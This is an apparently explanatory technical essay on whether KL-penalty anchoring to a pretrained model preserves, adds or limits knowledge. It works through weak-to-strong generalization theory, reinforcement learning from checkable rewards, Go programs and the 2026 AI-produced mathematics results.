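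In the simulations, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert only 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was close to perfect, and it improved as the experts kept more strictly to what they knew. Sharpening probably also raised these scores, because the paper takes the model's most likely answer by default. The setup favored high accuracy, since even in the least strict setting tested, an expert who knew everything about a topic was five times as likely to state a given fact about it as an expert who knew nothing about it. On a public forum, the ratio may be much lower, or even below one.

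This mechanism and averaging both deal with pooled knowledge. Someone among the authors already has the answer, or the authors between them favour it.

### Combining what different experts know

The remaining mechanism gives a model knowledge that its training text implies but doesn't state. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two facts, such as the birthplace of a certain person's employer. One expert knew the first fact, a different expert knew the second, and nobody knew both. No training text contained the answer. For a model to succeed, the facts have to fit into a shared structure, and the training data has to include enough examples of combined facts that joining facts is simpler than memorizing every case. The researchers therefore included up to 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer.

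A model with a billion parameters learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the two-step questions that crossed between experts. Crude shortcuts, based on which names and relations tend to occur together, scored 20%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of worked combinations, but what individual experts knew limited how many there were. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised accuracy to 37%. Having the model write out the intermediate fact before answering gave the largest gain, raising accuracy above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into choosing the right expert at each step.

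Don Swanson's fish-oil proposal was a combination of this kind, and these results suggest that a model could learn both parts of such a discovery but fail to connect them when answering directly. The models were small, and far larger ones may do better. Abreu and colleagues also note that their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills, so none of the three mechanisms supplies missing knowledge.

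### Why an anchor keeps the noise

A KL penalty keeps a model close to the full distribution of human answers. In the first chess position, a fine-tuned model that keeps the base model's probabilities plays no better than one author when sampled at a temperature of 1. These probabilities can produce the gain from averaging, but only after sharpening.

The penalty also discourages sharpening during fine-tuning. With the base model's probabilities first, raising the best move from 40% to 98%, as a temperature of 0.25 does, gives a penalty of about 1.6, which grows without limit as the other moves' probabilities approach zero. In the reverse order, the penalty for complete certainty about the best move is only 0.92, compared with 2.3 for complete certainty about one of the scattered mistakes. If averaging is the source of the useful knowledge, the reverse order obstructs it less.

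A developer can avoid the conflict by anchoring during training and sharpening afterwards. Suppose the weak supervisor's labels for this position give the best move 40% of the time and one particular mistake 60% of the time. A student that copies the labels and then always plays its most likely move is always wrong. With the base model first, a λ of 1, and a student free to fit the probabilities exactly, anchoring averages the labels with the base model's probabilities. The best move stays at 40%, and the mistake falls to 35%. At a temperature of 1, the anchored student is still right only 40% of the time, like its supervisor, but its most likely move is now the best one, so after sharpening it is right every time. This requires a λ above two thirds. At 0.05, the mistake still has a probability of about 58%.

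The same procedure backfires when the base model's most probable move is an error that many authors share. Anchoring preserves the 45% on the wrong move, and sharpening turns it into certainty. Sharpening also hides the disagreement among authors that the original probabilities of 45% and 40% indicated.

The other two mechanisms interact with anchoring differently. If specialists wrote most of the text on a subject, the base model already gives their answers most of the probability, and a KL penalty preserves this without any sharpening. If an answer depends on combining facts, the base model's direct answer may be much worse than its answer after writing out the steps, and a penalty applied only to direct answers preserves the worse one.

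## The case that anchoring can preserve knowledge but not add it

An anchored model's answer is a compromise between the training labels and the base model. If the base model is nearer the truth, the compromise is better than the labels, but on a question with two possible answers it is never better than the base model. This is the basis for the more modest claim that anchoring can preserve knowledge but not add it.

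### Averaging the labels with the base model

Take a question with two possible answers. Let s be the probability that the weak supervisor gives to the true answer, p the base model's probability for it, and q the fine-tuned model's. Suppose training finds the q that minimizes a weighted sum of the divergences from both sources, with weight w on the base model:

$$J(q) = (1-w)\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, s) + w\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

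The derivative of the first divergence is the difference between two log-odds (the log-odds of q is the logarithm of q divided by 1 − q), and the same goes for the second. Setting the derivative of J to zero therefore gives

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = (1-w)\log\frac{s}{1-s} + w\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so the final log-odds are the weighted average of the two sources' log-odds. With more than two answers the result is a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. Statisticians call it the logarithmic opinion pool, and *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) has a proof a few lines long. If q comes second in both divergences, the minimum is the ordinary average of the probabilities, (1 − w)s + wp.

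*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives both results. It uses "forward" for the direction that the target-tracking paper calls "reverse", so the order in the formula is a safer guide than the names. The usual label loss puts the labels first, so adding a KL penalty that puts the base model first gives the ordinary average, as in the example of the nine authors in ten, where w was λ/(1+λ).

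The table shows four cases in which the weak supervisor gives the truth a probability of 0.3 and both sources have equal weight.

| Base model's probability for the truth | Averaging log-odds | Averaging probabilities | Effect of the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.55 | The truth becomes the likelier answer |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | The error weakens but survives |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | The shared error stays as it was |
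| 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.16 | The error gets worse |

In the top row, the base model's odds on the truth are 4 and the supervisor's are 3/7, or about 0.43. Their geometric mean is 1.31, which is a probability of 0.57. The two methods differ most in the bottom row, because averaging log-odds gives a very confident source more influence. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an extreme example where probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5 combine to about 0.03, while their ordinary average is 0.25. Developers can also mix the directions by using the usual label loss with a penalty that puts the new model first. The four results are then 0.57, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.11.

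### When the average helps

With two answers, anchoring raises the probability of the truth if the base model assigns it a higher probability than the labels do, and lowers it if the base model assigns it a lower one. But for the truth to become the likelier answer at equal weights, the base model has to give it a probability above 1 − s, which is 0.7 in these cases. At a λ of 0.05, a base model that gives the truth 0.8 brings the truth's final probability to only 0.32.

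As w rises from 0 to 1, q moves steadily from s to p, so the best weight for any single question is one of the extremes. The developer should leave the base model alone (w = 1) if it is better than the labels, and drop the anchor (w = 0) if the labels are better. A weight in between is a hedge for when the developer can't tell which is better, and nobody can tell on a question that no human can answer.

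With three or more answers, the average can improve on both sources. Suppose the labels and the base model each give the truth a probability of 0.4. The labels give 0.59 to one error and 0.01 to another, and the base model reverses those two figures. Averaging the probabilities leaves the truth at 0.4 and each error at 0.3, so the truth ranks first although neither source ranked it first. Using the geometric mean instead raises the truth's probability to 0.72. This fits the remark in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) that multiplying distributions tends to give a more concentrated result than mixing them. As in the chess experiment, averaging reduces scattered errors but not shared ones.

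A Bayesian would add the log-odds of two independent sources rather than average them. If the starting odds were even and each source gave the true answer a probability of 0.6, adding would give about 0.69, while any average would stay at 0.6. But if the supervisor learned from the same writing as the model, adding log-odds counts the same evidence twice.

### The objection from shared parameters

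The calculation treats each question separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so labels on some questions can change its answers to others. The single-question result is therefore not an upper limit on what fine-tuning can do.

Suppose a base model writes like a typical forum user 80% of the time and like a specialist 20% of the time. On a hard question, the forum user gives the true answer a probability of 0.1 and the specialist gives it 0.9, so the base model gives it 0.26. The weak supervisor gives it 0.3. On easier questions, the forum user is right 50% of the time and the specialist 90%. If the model updates as a Bayesian would, each correct label on an easy question multiplies the odds on "specialist" by 1.8, so five labels raise those odds from 1 to 4 to nearly 5 to 1. Without any label on the hard question, the model's probability for its true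 answer rises to about 0.76, far above what the base model or the supervisor gave it.

Anchoring doesn't cause this improvement and may prevent it. On the hard question, a penalty of KL(base ‖ trained) would be 0.55 for the rise from 0.26 to 0.76, but only 0.24 for a fall from 0.26 to 0.05.

The specialist was already in the base model, so one can still describe the example as bringing out existing knowledge. A student that knows nothing at the start is a harder case for the modest claim. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyse such a student in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, using simple two-layer networks in which only the output weights change during training. Their teacher is a narrow network that fits the true function as well as its width allows. Their student is infinitely wide, starts by answering zero to everything, and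 sees only the teacher's answers. If training stops at the right time and the target is a suitably simple pattern, the student's error is roughly the square of the teacher's, so a teacher error of 0.01 would suggest a student error on the order of 0.0001. If training goes on indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher exactly.

The student gains because it picks up simple patterns first. It learns the target before it learns the teacher's more complicated mistakes. Stopping early keeps a network near its starting point, so it is a loose form of anchoring, and here it helps although the starting point contains no beliefs about the answer. That is a real exception to the idea that an anchor needs something better than the labels to hold on to. But the network's preference for simple patterns does the work, and it can't replace what the teacher lacks. When the teacher is too narrow to represent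 the target at all, the student does not improve on it in any substantial way. (The results for these networks also depend on an assumption about random features that Oliveira and Paquette support with simulations but don't prove.)

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, the right answer depends on one hidden direction in the data that the student has to find. A student that starts in a random direction fails even with correct labels. If pretraining has left it close enough to the right direction, labels from a weaker supervisor improve it at first, but it then stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias. The paper proves this only for starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, depending on the network's activation function, though in simulations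 it worked from as far as about 50 degrees away.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Yao and colleagues assume limited data and a hard target, one with no linear or quadratic trend for an untrained student to learn. They acknowledge that in other theoretical settings a student can beat its teacher without pretraining. They also have some direct evidence from language models, based on hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students outperformed their teachers only when taken from later in pretraining. Questions beyond human knowledge are presumably more like the hard target, which makes the student's starting point important.

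### Drawing out a way of answering that the model already has

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo et al., 2025) turns the specialist example into a theory. It treats the base model as a mixture of "concepts", or ways of answering, where concept k has weight α_k. The developer wants concept k*, which the weak supervisor uses but carries out badly. In the paper's main illustration, the developer wants answers in the style of a pirate. The weak supervisor, a small model called Falcon-7B, talked like a pirate but named John Wayne as the lead in a film that starred Paul Newman.

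Their theory includes anchoring, as a pull of strength η towards the base model's average answer. If the supervisor's squared bias is ε²_weak and the base model's is ε²_base, the expected error of the fine-tuned model satisfies

$$\text{error} \ge \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{weak}}^2 + \eta^2\, \varepsilon_{\text{base}}^2}{(1+\eta)^2}$$

plus a further term that is never negative. With both squared biases equal to 1 and η equal to 1, this floor is 0.5, so mixing may help. But when both sources are biased, no value of η brings the floor to zero. Two biases in opposite directions could cancel, as when one source guesses 8, the other guesses 12 and the answer is 10. The assumptions exclude this, because the supervisor's mistakes never point away from the base model's.

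Somerstep and colleagues propose a different use of the weak labels. They put several of them into a prompt as examples, have the base model answer new questions in the same manner, and fine-tune on those answers. For GPT-3.5, this produced a pirate who named Paul Newman. In the theory, the error that comes from choosing the wrong concept is at most proportional to

$$\sum_{k \ne k^*} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\, e^{-n\rho}$$

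where n is the number of examples in the prompt and ρ measures how informative each one is. A rare concept is not much of an obstacle. If k* has a weight of 0.01, the ratios add up to 99, and with an invented ρ of 0.5, twenty examples bring the sum down to about 0.004. If k* has a weight of zero, the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore depends on the base model already having the right way of answering.

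It also makes other strong assumptions. The concepts must be entirely distinct from one another, and the supervisor's errors must not resemble any of the wrong concepts. The base model must also treat the examples as independent draws, which the paper itself calls a strong assumption.

They also tried a rough substitute for anchoring, which preserved what the model knew but blocked most of what the developer wanted it to learn. It gave GPT-4o-mini both the weak model's answer and its own answer to each training question. With Llama-2-7B as supervisor, a GPT-4o grader scored the result 7.9 out of 10 for content on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only 2.4 for pirate style. Fine-tuning on the answers from the prompting method scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style.

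Somerstep and colleagues also argue for a stricter test than PGR. A student that beats its supervisor may still be worse than it was before fine-tuning, so they count weak supervision as a success only if the student also beats its earlier version. In their mathematics experiments, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on weak labels often made it substantially worse, while the prompting method improved it. The comparison with the base model matters for anchoring because a developer can always match that model by not fine-tuning it.

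The follow-up by Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, drops the restriction to linear functions and examines which methods are consistent, meaning their estimates approach the truth as the data grows. Training on a mixture of weak labels and base-model answers is in general not consistent, because more data only gives a more precise estimate of a biased mixture. The prompting method also keeps some bias, since a prompt of limited length rarely rules out the wrong concepts completely.

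A third procedure is consistent under the researchers' assumptions. It identifies the separate concepts in the base model's answers and in the supervisor's, matches them, and takes the proportions from the supervisor and the content from the base model. In a small test with two personas, the researchers sorted the base model's answers into clusters and fine-tuned on the cluster nearest the weak labels. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. The researchers describe the procedure as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. It also works only if the strong model's answers are right once the concept is right, which is the point in dispute for questions beyond human knowledge.

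### How much pretraining has to supply

Weak labels might instead teach a model a way of answering that it had only partly learned before. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* formalizes this for a two-layer network. Pretraining has narrowed down the direction in the data that matters for the target task to a subspace, but hasn't identified the direction itself. In a simulation where the subspace had 128 of the 1,024 dimensions, relevant neurons whose overlap with the right direction started at 0.09 or more (1 is perfect) reached an overlap of about 0.95.

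This requires less from pretraining than the mixture theory does, but more from the supervisor. The theorem's upper bound on the error in the student's direction can't be lower than the supervisor's own error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will be better at the target task. The student improves on the supervisor only by keeping its knowledge of other tasks.

The paper proves this only for the first layer of the network. Its discussion of the output layer gives a reason for anchoring. The supervisor's labels carry no information about the other tasks, so retraining the output layer on those labels would push the weights for the other tasks towards zero. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights, similar to a KL penalty, might prevent that, preserving old knowledge while the network learns the new direction from the labels.

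Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, do guarantee an improvement on the target task. They keep the features that the student learned in pretraining fixed and train only a simple function on top, usually the last layer. The student picks whichever function comes closest to the supervisor's answers. With squared errors averaged over all questions, they prove that

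$$\text{error}(\text{student}) \le \text{error}(\text{supervisor}) - \text{misfit}$$

where the misfit is the remaining squared difference between student and supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 1.0 and the misfit is 0.4, the student's error is at most 0.6.

The proof is geometric. It assumes that the functions available to the student form a convex set (the average of any two is also in it) and that the truth is in this set. The supervisor's function may lie outside it. The student learns the function in the set nearest to the supervisor's. Because the set is convex, this function is closer than the supervisor's to every point in the set, including the truth. The student improves on the supervisor because its features can't express some of the supervisor's mistakes. If the student is flexible enough to copy every mistake, the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain.

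*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification and KL divergence. Both results require suitable features. In a related analysis, *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student with poorly suited features never outperformed a well-tuned teacher, but one with better features could.

The theorem by Charikar and colleagues does not include an anchor, and disagreement caused by an anchor is not necessarily a good sign. In the bottom row of the earlier table, the anchored model disagrees with its supervisor and is further from the truth. However, a hard limit on how far the student may move from the base model also defines a convex set, so the theorem covers that kind of anchor if the truth lies within the limit. Suppose the true value is 1, the label is 0.3 and the base model's answer is 0.8.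 If the student must stay within 0.3 of the base model, it stops at 0.5, which cuts the squared error from 0.49 to 0.25. If the base model's answer is instead 0.02 and the limit is 0.1, the truth lies outside the limit. The student then stops at 0.12, and the squared error rises to 0.77.

On real data, a model's features can rarely represent the truth exactly, so the inequality usually holds only approximately. Charikar and colleagues tested it on predictions of molecules' physical properties. On one dataset, the best student's error was 1.07, higher than the 0.90 obtained by subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error. The calculation was still useful for choosing between students, since the one with the lowest predicted error among the eight was the best.

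### Which knowledge these results reach

All of these theories can account for knowledge pooled from many people. If the base model has learned from thousands of forum posts how often a drug disturbs sleep, and the supervisor's labels repeat the common claim that it doesn't, averaging the two preserves part of the model's better estimate. If the model usually repeats that claim too but sometimes answers as a careful epidemiologist would, the mixture theory describes how labels on other questions could make it answer that way more often.

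The assumptions start to matter for implied knowledge. Before 1986, a model might have learned both halves of Swanson's fish-oil argument and still given his proposal a very low probability. Averaging would then keep that probability low, as in the bottom row of the table. The results by Somerstep and colleagues apply only if some way of answering with a positive weight already makes the connection. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* allows the student to learn the connection, but requires a supervisor who has nearly made it. The theorem by Charikar and colleagues applies most broadly. It requires only that the right answer be a simple function of the pretrained features, even if nobody has drawn the conclusion and the base model gives it a low probability. Whether that holds for an undiscovered treatment is unknown, and it seems less likely the more steps the inference takes.

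For absent knowledge, such as the mass of an undetected planet, pretraining gives the model no concept to elicit and no feature that predicts the answer, so new information has to come from the training signal. If a supervisor had rough measurements of many such planets, a student might smooth out some of the error, much as the student that Oliveira and Paquette studied did with its teacher's mistakes. The knowledge would still have come from the measurements, and an anchor to the base model's guess would help only where that guess was better than the measurement. A reward for correct answers could also add new information, though an anchor may then keep the model from finding those answers.

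## The case that anchoring holds back a learner that must find new answers

On some tasks nobody can supply the right answer, but a computer can check one. A proof checker can accept or reject a proof of an open conjecture, and the rules of a game determine who won. Reinforcement learning uses such checks in place of labels. A program gives each of the model's attempts a reward (say, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), and training raises the probability of attempts that earned a high reward. This setup has no weak supervisor whose mistakes an anchor could correct. An anchor may still hinder learning, because the base model hardly ever gives a new answer, and a KL penalty discourages the model from giving such an answer more often.

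### What the penalty does to a rare answer

The developer usually maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty:

$$J(p_{\text{new}}) = \sum_y p_{\text{new}}(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β is the weight on the penalty. The new model's probabilities come first, and this order penalizes adopting unlikely answers more than the reverse order would. Zhou (2026) says in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that this order is practical because the training samples come from the new model.

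To find the maximum, define a reweighted version of the base model:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(p_{\text{new}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p^*)$$

Only the second term depends on the new model, and it is zero when the new model equals p*. The best anchored model is therefore p*, which is the base model with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

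Suppose the correct answer has a probability of one in a million under the base model and earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0. When β is 0.1, the correct answer's odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its final probability is about 2%. The final probability passes 50% when β is about 0.072. When β is 0.05, the factor is about 485 million and the final probability is 99.8%. If the base model gives the correct answer a probability of exactly zero, that probability stays at zero for every β.

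With weak labels, anchoring averaged the log-odds of two sources, so on a question with two possible answers it could not do better than the base model. A reward instead adds 1/β to the base model's log-odds, so an anchored model can do far better than its base. The result depends heavily on the order of the two distributions in the divergence. If the base model's probabilities come first, an answer that starts at one in a million ends at about 90% when β is 0.1 and 95% when β is 0.05, and these figures barely depend on the starting probability.

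*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no real language model gives any sequence of tokens a probability of exactly zero. The practical limit is therefore how many attempts a developer can run, since the model has to produce an answer before a reward can reinforce it. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, the program draws a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. Zhou calculates that if an answer has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt, a group of eight will miss it about 92% of the time. For the one-in-a-million answer, a developer would need about 125,000 such groups on average to see it once.

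Dropping the penalty does not help with this at first, because an unanchored learner draws its first attempts from the same base model. Later, training on easier problems may teach the model steps that make the hard answer more likely, and a strong anchor would also hold back that change.

### Go with and without human games

The best-known case of a learner doing better without human examples comes from the board game Go. DeepMind trained a network for its program AlphaGo to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it by having it play against itself and combined it with a search through possible continuations. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero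 started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won by 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

DeepMind also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of training.

The human-trained network only imitated human play, so this comparison doesn't show what happens to a learner that starts from human play and then improves on it. AlphaGo Master is closer to that case, because it used much the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and relied on some hand-designed features of the board. Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, so starting from human play did not keep it at human level. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for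 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Starting from human games may have made Master weaker, though the hand-designed features could also explain part of the gap.

The original AlphaGo is also some evidence for the value of human knowledge. Its search worked better when the imitation network suggested moves than when the stronger self-play network did. The developers attributed this to people considering a wider range of promising moves, while self-play had concentrated on one.

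A KL penalty acts as an anchor throughout, whereas further training can overwrite a starting point. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added to a search program a penalty for departing from a network that imitates human players. In chess and Go, the resulting players were stronger than the imitation network and matched human moves more often. A moderate anchor therefore left room to improve on imitation. But the main comparison was with a model of ordinary human play, a much lower standard than AlphaGo Zero.

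Starting from nothing is harder in language than in Go. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, picking tokens at random would produce a particular 20-token answer once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the pretrained prior a double-edged sword for this reason. A language model would almost never earn a reward without the prior, but the prior also makes nearly every attempt follow a pattern that the base model already had. Attempts that depart from those patterns are mostly nonsense and earn nothing.

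### The many-attempts test

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything that the base model could not already do. Their test gives both models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A base model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only makes such rare answers more frequent, the trained model will be far ahead on a single attempt, but the base model will catch up as the number of attempts grows. This would resemble sharpening, except that training rewards correct answers rather than popular ones. If training has added new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead even when both models get many attempts.

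The results mostly fitted the first pattern. The table shows the scores of a seven-billion-parameter base model on competition mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

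Given many attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, a method called distillation, outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts both had.

A model can pass this test by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For the base model, they found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. They also acknowledge that even random tokens would succeed with an astronomical number of attempts, so any boundary found this way depends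 on how many attempts are allowed.

A base model's failure is also hard to interpret, because a long solution can be very unlikely even if the model gives every step a high probability. An answer of 2,000 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a total probability of about one in 540 million. The chance of some correct answer is higher, since other wordings would be just as good. Even success within 256 attempts is useful only if there is a way to tell which attempt is right. On a question beyond human knowledge, this requires an automatic checker or a person who can recognize an answer they could not have found.

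### Problems that the base model never solved

In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia disputed that conclusion. They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems its starting model could not solve in any number of attempts they allowed. Results since then have varied a good deal with the kind of task.

On ordinary mathematics, new ability seems to be rare. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects problems that base models fail to solve in 1,024 attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved only a modest share of them, while two distilled models solved 59% and 66%. On AIME 2025, a model trained with the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* solved every problem that either the base model or a GRPO-trained model solved, plus three that neither could.

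*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) looks at the steps inside solutions, which avoids the difficulty with long answers. Language models picked out steps that the trained model used and the base model lacked. One author checked these claims by hand in a random sample of 50 pairs of solutions and upheld fewer than half. Nine of the ten new steps that were upheld also appeared in other samples from the base model. On the paper's measure of newly reached problems, only a later version of ProRL scored above 0.02, and only when answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens and problems that the base model had left unfinished were counted generously.

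The results are different when researchers design tasks that need an unfamiliar method. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the usual method became too long for a 256-token limit as the problems got harder. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them reliably within 16 attempts. Each group had only 16 problems, but this is good evidence that training can make a practically unreachable solution common, at least on artificial problems.

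Some reports of new abilities rest on fewer attempts. *PRISM* (2026) describes programming problems that a model failed 16 times and later learned to solve. But a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time, so the model could probably solve some of these problems from the start. In *KARL* (2026), a trained model that searches for information did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. That is a large gain, but 16 attempts are too few to show what the base model could never do.

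When a base model's attempts all fail, developers can give it smaller steps to learn from. Suppose a solution has six steps and the base model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It gets the whole solution right once in a million attempts, but if each step is rewarded separately, it needs only about ten attempts per step to succeed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on a family of programming problems that the base model never solved, giving credit for each test a program passed. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose suddenly. Rewarding only complete solutions from the start had failed. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) overcame the same obstacle by adding easier problems to the training data.

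Another way is to show the model some solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write out reasoning for 20 problems near the limit of what the student could do, then continued with reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. No such teacher exists for a question that no person or machine can answer yet. Partial credit and easier problems remain possible, but only for tasks that divide into parts someone can check.

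### Whether the anchor is what confines the model

Most studies in this dispute compare trained models with their base models, not anchored models with unanchored ones. Trained models can stay within the base model's reach even without a KL penalty. Yue and colleagues removed the penalty when they compared six training algorithms, following recipes such as DAPO (2025) that drop it to avoid constraining the model. The resulting models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the test problems within 256 attempts, compared with 69.1% for the base model. They most likely stayed within its reach because successful attempts on harder problems were scarce.

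In a separate comparison, Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. The model did about as well on a single attempt as one trained without the penalty, but much worse with 128 attempts. This is the most direct evidence here that an anchor does harm, but it is puzzling. In the formula for the best anchored model, with a β of 0.001, a reward of 1 can raise an answer's probability from one in 10⁴³⁰ to more than half. An anchor that weak should hardly restrict which answers the model can adopt, and any effect it had should have been to preserve the base model's variety. The harm presumably came from the training process rather than the optimum, and the experiment is worth repeating on other models before relying on it.

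Zhou's experiment suggests that anchoring can help instead. It applied ordinary reinforcement learning to problems that the base model solved at least once in eight tries, and replaced the reward with a KL penalty on the rest. This did better than GRPO alone in three training runs, both on a single attempt and on many. Zhou argues that training on easier problems changes parameters that all problems share, so rare correct answers to a hard problem can disappear before the model ever samples one and gets a reward for it. The anchor prevented that loss, but Zhou states that it does not produce solutions the base model lacks. The experiment tested only one model family on mathematics.

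ProRL keeps a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. The one-in-a-million example shows why this could matter. With a β of 0.1, the first round of training raises the probability of the correct answer to about 2%. If the trained model then becomes the anchor, a second round raises it to 99.8%. Each round limits how far the model moves, but there is no fixed limit on the total. After the first replacement, however, the anchor no longer holds the model to its pretrained beliefs, so the method's success would not be evidence for preserving them.

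### New mathematics in 2026

In 2026, AI systems proved some theorems that no human had proved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes one of the more transparent tests, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none.

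In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once. It succeeded in all six attempts at one problem, but in only one of three attempts at each of two others. All 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000.

There is strong evidence that these five answers are correct, because a separate program checks that each proof establishes exactly the statement in question. Nobody knew a solution to these problems when the models were trained. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them in a large release from OpenAI.

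That release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, appeared on 6 October and contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that an average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that one fixed procedure produced most of the results, though not two of the prominent ones.

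Outside verification of this release is much less complete. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Even a valid Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. An independent group of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed the findings.

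The proofs that have passed such checks refute the strongest form of the claim that a model trained on human text stops at human beliefs. They are implied knowledge, since each theorem follows from accepted axioms. Some also build closely on recent human work. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that the result had passed a formal check in Lean, but Scientific American reported that the approach came from two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. An earlier Scientific American article quoted experts who said that two of OpenAI's most exciting results from the summer used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. A model that finishes an argument humans have started still produces new knowledge, but the result may be closer to its training text than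 readers would expect from such a famous problem.

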